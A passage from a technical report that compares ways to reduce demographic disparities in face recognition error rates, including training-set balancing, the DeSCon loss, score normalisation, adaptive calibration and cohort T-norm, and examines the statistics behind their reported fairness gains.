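Raising the African share from 25% to 30% cut the variance in accuracy by 39% and left the mean almost unchanged, but this comparison probably overstates the effect. The accuracies appear to come from one training run per mix, and 21 of the 22 mixes closest to balance had a lower variance than the balanced set, including the one with 30% Caucasian faces, so the balanced run's variance was probably high by chance. The difference in variance between the mix with 40% African faces (9.40) and the one with 40% Caucasian faces (16.51) is better evidence that extra African faces help.

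Part of the advantage may come from how the photographs were framed. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training set than in the RFW test set, while African and Caucasian faces are framed similarly in both. Their network trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian pairs, lower than the networks trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on Caucasian faces (76.4%). Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face in the same way, and their Asian-only network did better on Asian pairs than their other single-group networks. In both studies, the African-only network performed best across all groups among the four single-group networks.

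Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding the same number of photographs to a training set. Adding five more photographs of each person already in the set raised accuracy more than adding new people, in all but one combination of training and test group.

#### Counting people by degree

Balancing a training set by label also assumes that everyone with the same label contributes equally to that group, which *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) disputes. A classifier scores how strongly each photograph resembles each of four ethnic groups. One of the paper's methods averages these scores for each person, then for each labelled group. It finds the group with the lowest average for its own label, removes the person in that group with the lowest score, and repeats.

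Neto and colleagues removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people and trained more than 65 networks. Networks trained on the reduced sets were fairer and more accurate than networks trained on equally large sets made by removing people at random while keeping the groups equal, and some matched or beat the network trained on everyone. The method discards the people whose faces the classifier rates least typical of their label, including people of mixed ancestry. The network may then serve these people worse, and a test with four fixed groups would not show it.

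### A loss that separates look-alikes within a group

Linghu and colleagues observe that balancing can move the averages of the score distributions, while false matches at strict thresholds come from the tail. Their August 2026 method, DeSCon (demographic-based supervised contrastive loss), adds a second term to the ArcFace loss that acts directly on the tail.

ArcFace compares each photograph with the centres that stand for people. The added term compares photographs with each other. For the embedding a of one photograph, it is

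L_sup(a) = −(1/|P|) · Σ_p log [ e^(s·cos(a, p)) / Σ_x e^(s·cos(a, x)) ]

The first sum runs over P, the set of other photographs of the same person in the training batch. The second sum runs over P and a selection of photographs of other people. The loss falls when a moves closer to the photographs in P and further from the selected photographs of other people. Because the scale s is 64, the other people's photographs most similar to a contribute far more to the second sum than the rest. If one has a similarity of 0.50 to a and another has 0.40, the first adds about 600 times as much to the sum, so almost all of the push away from the two is away from the first.

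Linghu and colleagues tried three ways of selecting the strangers. DeSCon-All uses everyone else in the batch, and DeSCon-WG uses only people from the same demographic group. DeSCon-Hard uses the ten people from the same group who look most like the person in the photograph. Every batch includes mated pairs from every group. If the training set is unbalanced, the loss also gives more weight to photographs from the smaller groups.

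The DeSCon-Hard researchers trained on BUPT-Balancedface and published Gini coefficients instead of each group's error rates. The table compares ArcFace alone with DeSCon-Hard, which they recommend.

| Test set and network | Loss | Mated pairs accepted | Gini, FMR | Gini, FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, 50 layers | ArcFace | 74.09% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW, 50 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 74.69% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
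| RFW, 100 layers | ArcFace | 75.35% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| RFW, 100 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 75.78% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| BFW, 50 layers | ArcFace | 76.57% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW, 50 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 77.39% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| BFW, 100 layers | ArcFace | 77.95% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| BFW, 100 layers | DeSCon-Hard | 79.89% | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The results for false non-matches are more reliable. The networks missed about a quarter of the mated pairs, so the coefficients are based on many errors, and DeSCon-Hard lowered the coefficients by 10% to 16% in all four comparisons. The overall FNMR also fell, so the gap between groups narrowed in percentage points too.

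False matches were much rarer. With so few errors, the Gini coefficient can take only certain values, so the number of errors can be inferred from it. Every published FMR coefficient on RFW is within 0.001 of an odd number divided by 33, as 11 false matches across four groups would produce. The coefficients on BFW fit 27 false matches across its eight subgroups. If these counts are right, moving one false match from one group to another can change the RFW coefficient by 0.06 to 0.18. The improvement on RFW would then amount to one false match changing groups for the 50-layer network, and could be as few as two for the 100-layer network. The largest improvement, on BFW, would require at least four of the 27 to change groups. The coefficient improved in all four comparisons, but the size of the effect on false matches is still largely unknown.

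DeSCon has little effect on overall accuracy. DeSCon-Hard accepted 0.4 to 1.9 points more mated pairs than ArcFace in the comparisons above and stayed within 0.4 points of it on five standard tests. Linghu and colleagues also tested MixFairFace, which needs no demographic labels and made FNMRs on RFW more equal than any DeSCon variant did. But on IJB-C, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, its 50-layer network accepted 73.4% of mated pairs, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace.

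Linghu and colleagues also trained ordinary ArcFace on the larger, unbalanced BUPT-GlobalFace. The resulting network's FNMRs were more equal than those of the network trained on the balanced set, with a Gini coefficient of 0.06 against 0.13 on RFW and 0.13 against 0.20 on BFW. Here again, a larger unbalanced set did better than a balanced one, at least for false non-matches.

### Correcting scores after the comparison

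Some methods correct a network's scores without changing the network, to try to make a given score mean the same thing for everyone. An agency can therefore use them with a network it has already bought.

#### Local thresholds

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, proposed doing this without demographic labels. Their program sorts a collection of embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces. For each cluster it finds the local threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and it finds one global threshold t for the whole collection. When the system compares photographs i and j, whose clusters have the thresholds t_i and t_j, it adjusts the score s:

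s′ = s − ½ [(t_i − t) + (t_j − t)]

Suppose the global threshold is 0.35. Two strangers from a crowded region, where the local threshold is 0.45, score 0.40, so the system would falsely match them. The correction lowers their score to 0.30. In a sparse region with a local threshold of 0.25, two photographs of one person score 0.30. The correction raises their score to 0.40, so the system accepts them.

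On ColorFeret, a set of photographs of about 1,200 people taken under controlled conditions, the method cut the FaceNet network's FNMR from 31.8% to 25.5% for Asian people and from 24.9% to 23.6% for Black people. It raised the rate for White people from 10.9% to 12.8%, so the gap narrowed partly because errors increased for the group that had the fewest. The overall FNMR fell from 14.6% to 13.4% on ColorFeret and from 0.62% to 0.29% on MORPH. Terhörst and colleagues report each group's FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, which does not show how false matches were divided among the groups.

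The method has not kept its advantage as networks have improved since 2020. When Linghu and colleagues applied it to their ArcFace networks, the FMR coefficients on RFW stayed the same and the FNMR coefficients barely changed.

#### Adaptive calibration

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) replaces the clusters with a continuous correction. An ordinary calibration formula turns a higher score into a higher probability of a match. This keeps every pair in the same order, so a threshold on the probability accepts the same pairs as some threshold on the score, and the gaps between groups remain. Adaptive calibration also uses the midpoint between the two embeddings, which shows where the pair lies in the embedding space, so two pairs with the same similarity score can receive different probabilities.

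The simplest version, AC-Linear, is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · [m, s] + b)

Here m is the midpoint, s is the similarity score, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from a calibration set of pairs known to be matches or non-matches. AC-Density starts from an ordinary calibration and adds a correction based on m, s and the average distance from m to its 20 nearest midpoints in the calibration set. A third version, a small neural network with 527,361 parameters, was usually less accurate than the other two at strict thresholds. None of the three versions uses demographic labels.

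Brown and Russell measured each group's AUROC, the probability that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair. The table shows these AUROCs on RFW, in per cent, for a 100-layer ArcFace network and for MagFace, which uses a different margin loss.

| Network | Calibration | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | None | 97.52 | 96.33 | 98.79 | 97.28 |
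| ArcFace | AC-Linear | 98.25 | 96.99 | 98.88 | 97.92 |
| ArcFace | AC-Density | 98.58 | 97.45 | 99.21 | 98.42 |
| MagFace | None | 95.61 | 94.19 | 97.56 | 95.61 |
| MagFace | AC-Linear | 96.45 | 94.86 | 97.83 | 96.48 |
| MagFace | AC-Density | 97.33 | 96.02 | 98.57 | 97.33 |

AUROC rose for every group, and it rose more for Asian faces, the worst-off group, than for Caucasian faces. But AUROC covers all possible thresholds, most of which would be far too lax for a border gate. The next table gives results at one shared threshold with an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates, in percentage points.

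| Network | Calibration | All mated pairs accepted | Lowest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | None | 61.7% | 56.9% | 9.9 |
| ArcFace | AC-Linear | 63.7% | 59.4% | 8.1 |
| ArcFace | AC-Density | 64.9% | 57.0% | 18.0 |
| AdaFace | None | 70.8% | 66.3% | 10.2 |
| AdaFace | AC-Linear | 70.7% | 66.9% | 6.9 |
| AdaFace | AC-Density | 72.4% | 65.4% | 15.5 |
| MagFace | None | 49.6% | 44.5% | 12.0 |
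| MagFace | AC-Linear | 50.4% | 46.7% | 7.6 |
| MagFace | AC-Density | 46.6% | 39.0% | 21.4 |

AC-Density, the better version by AUROC, widened the gap for all three networks, and with MagFace it lowered the worst-off group's acceptance rate by more than five points. AC-Linear narrowed the gap for all three and raised the worst-off group's rate by 0.6 to 2.5 points. These figures are noisy because each of RFW's ten test portions has about 1,200 non-mated pairs, so an FMR of 1 in 1,000 allows roughly one false match per portion. On the larger BFW, both versions changed the worst-off group's rate by less than one point, and AC-Linear lowered overall acceptance by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

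The correction also depends on the pairs used to fit it. When Brown and Russell kept only 5% of the African calibration pairs, AC-Linear still ranked African pairs better than ordinary calibration did, but its probabilities for them became less accurate. They warn that a correction learned on one source of photographs may not suit another, so an agency would need photograph pairs of known identity from its own cameras.

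#### Separate thresholds with real labels

Brown and Russell also tested a separate threshold for each group, based on the true demographic labels. With ArcFace on RFW, at an overall FMR of 1%, this narrowed the gap in FMR between groups from 1.8 to 1.3 points but doubled the gap in acceptance rates, from 8.0 to 16.1 points. As with Black subjects in the British police test, moving a group's threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a method that separates the group's mated and non-mated pairs more clearly, which is the strongest argument for using location as well as score.

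#### Comparing each face with a cohort

Geradts's correction, top-100 T-norm, needs only scores. The system compares the questioned image with a cohort of 600 synthetic faces of mixed origin and keeps the 100 highest scores. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation is σ, the corrected score is

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

Score normalization lowers the match scores of a face that resembles many strangers, because its mean similarity to them (μ) is high. The method does not require knowing the person's demographic group.

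On the synthetic video described earlier, the correction cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group FMR from 33 to 12. It also cut the overall FNMR from 53% to 30%, a much larger gain in accuracy than any other method here achieved, though the initial error rate was very high. The distortion of likelihood ratios between the most and least favoured groups fell from a factor of 5.6 to 2.3. Differences between groups remained, and the gap between women and men did not shrink.

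Results on real faces were similar. Geradts degraded FairFace photographs to CCTV quality, and across seven recognisers the correction reduced the ratio of the highest to the lowest group FMR from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. On BFW, it slightly increased the ratio between women's and men's FMRs.

The correction produced misleading results when Geradts converted scores into forensic evidence. He tested it on SCface, a set of surveillance pictures of 130 mostly Croatian people, with a calibration fitted to synthetic CCTV stills. After top-100 T-norm, 4% to 7% of pairs showing different people received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly supports a match. Plain T-norm, which uses the scores against the whole cohort, gave misleading evidence in only 0.5% of pairs. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of a calibration fitted to SCface itself.

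### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What has to change | Demographic labels | Usable on a system already bought | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | New network | For everyone in the training set | No | Smaller than the effect of more photographs |
| DeSCon-Hard | New network, with under 1% more training time | For everyone in the training set | No | 0.4 to 1.9 points more mated pairs accepted |
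| Separate threshold per group | Thresholds | For everyone the system compares | Yes | 2 to 3 points more accepted on RFW, almost no change on BFW |
| Fair score normalisation | Clusters and local thresholds | None | Yes, with access to embeddings | Better on most 2020 tests, often worse on newer networks |
| AC-Linear | A formula fitted to known pairs | None | Yes, with access to embeddings | Up to 2 points more accepted on RFW, slightly fewer on BFW |
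| Top-100 T-norm | 600 extra comparisons per image | None | Yes, scores are enough | FNMR cut from 53% to 30% on synthetic video |

An agency that installs a retrained network has to recompute every stored embedding, because embeddings from different networks are not comparable. Terhörst and colleagues point out that recomputing them requires the original face images. The British police would have to reprocess about 19 million photographs. Phone owners would have to enrol again, but passports would not be affected because they store a photograph.

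Correcting the scores, raising a shared threshold and adjusting the exposure when taking the picture don't require retraining the model. But a vendor may give its customers only scores, which rules out methods that need the embeddings. T-norm needs only scores, so Geradts could apply it to the commercial System C.

Demographic labels raise legal and practical problems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specially restricts data that reveal ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify a person. A developer can confine the labels for a balanced set or for DeSCon to the training data, but separate thresholds require a label for every traveller or suspect. In a criminal case, that label would become part of the calculation of evidence. Geradts considers this impractical.

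Corrections that use no group labels in operation still need them for testing. The EU's AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk and, as Geradts notes, requires providers to examine their data for possible bias. Without a test set labelled by group, neither the vendor nor the buyer can tell whether a label-free correction has narrowed the gap or widened it, as AC-Density did at the strict threshold.
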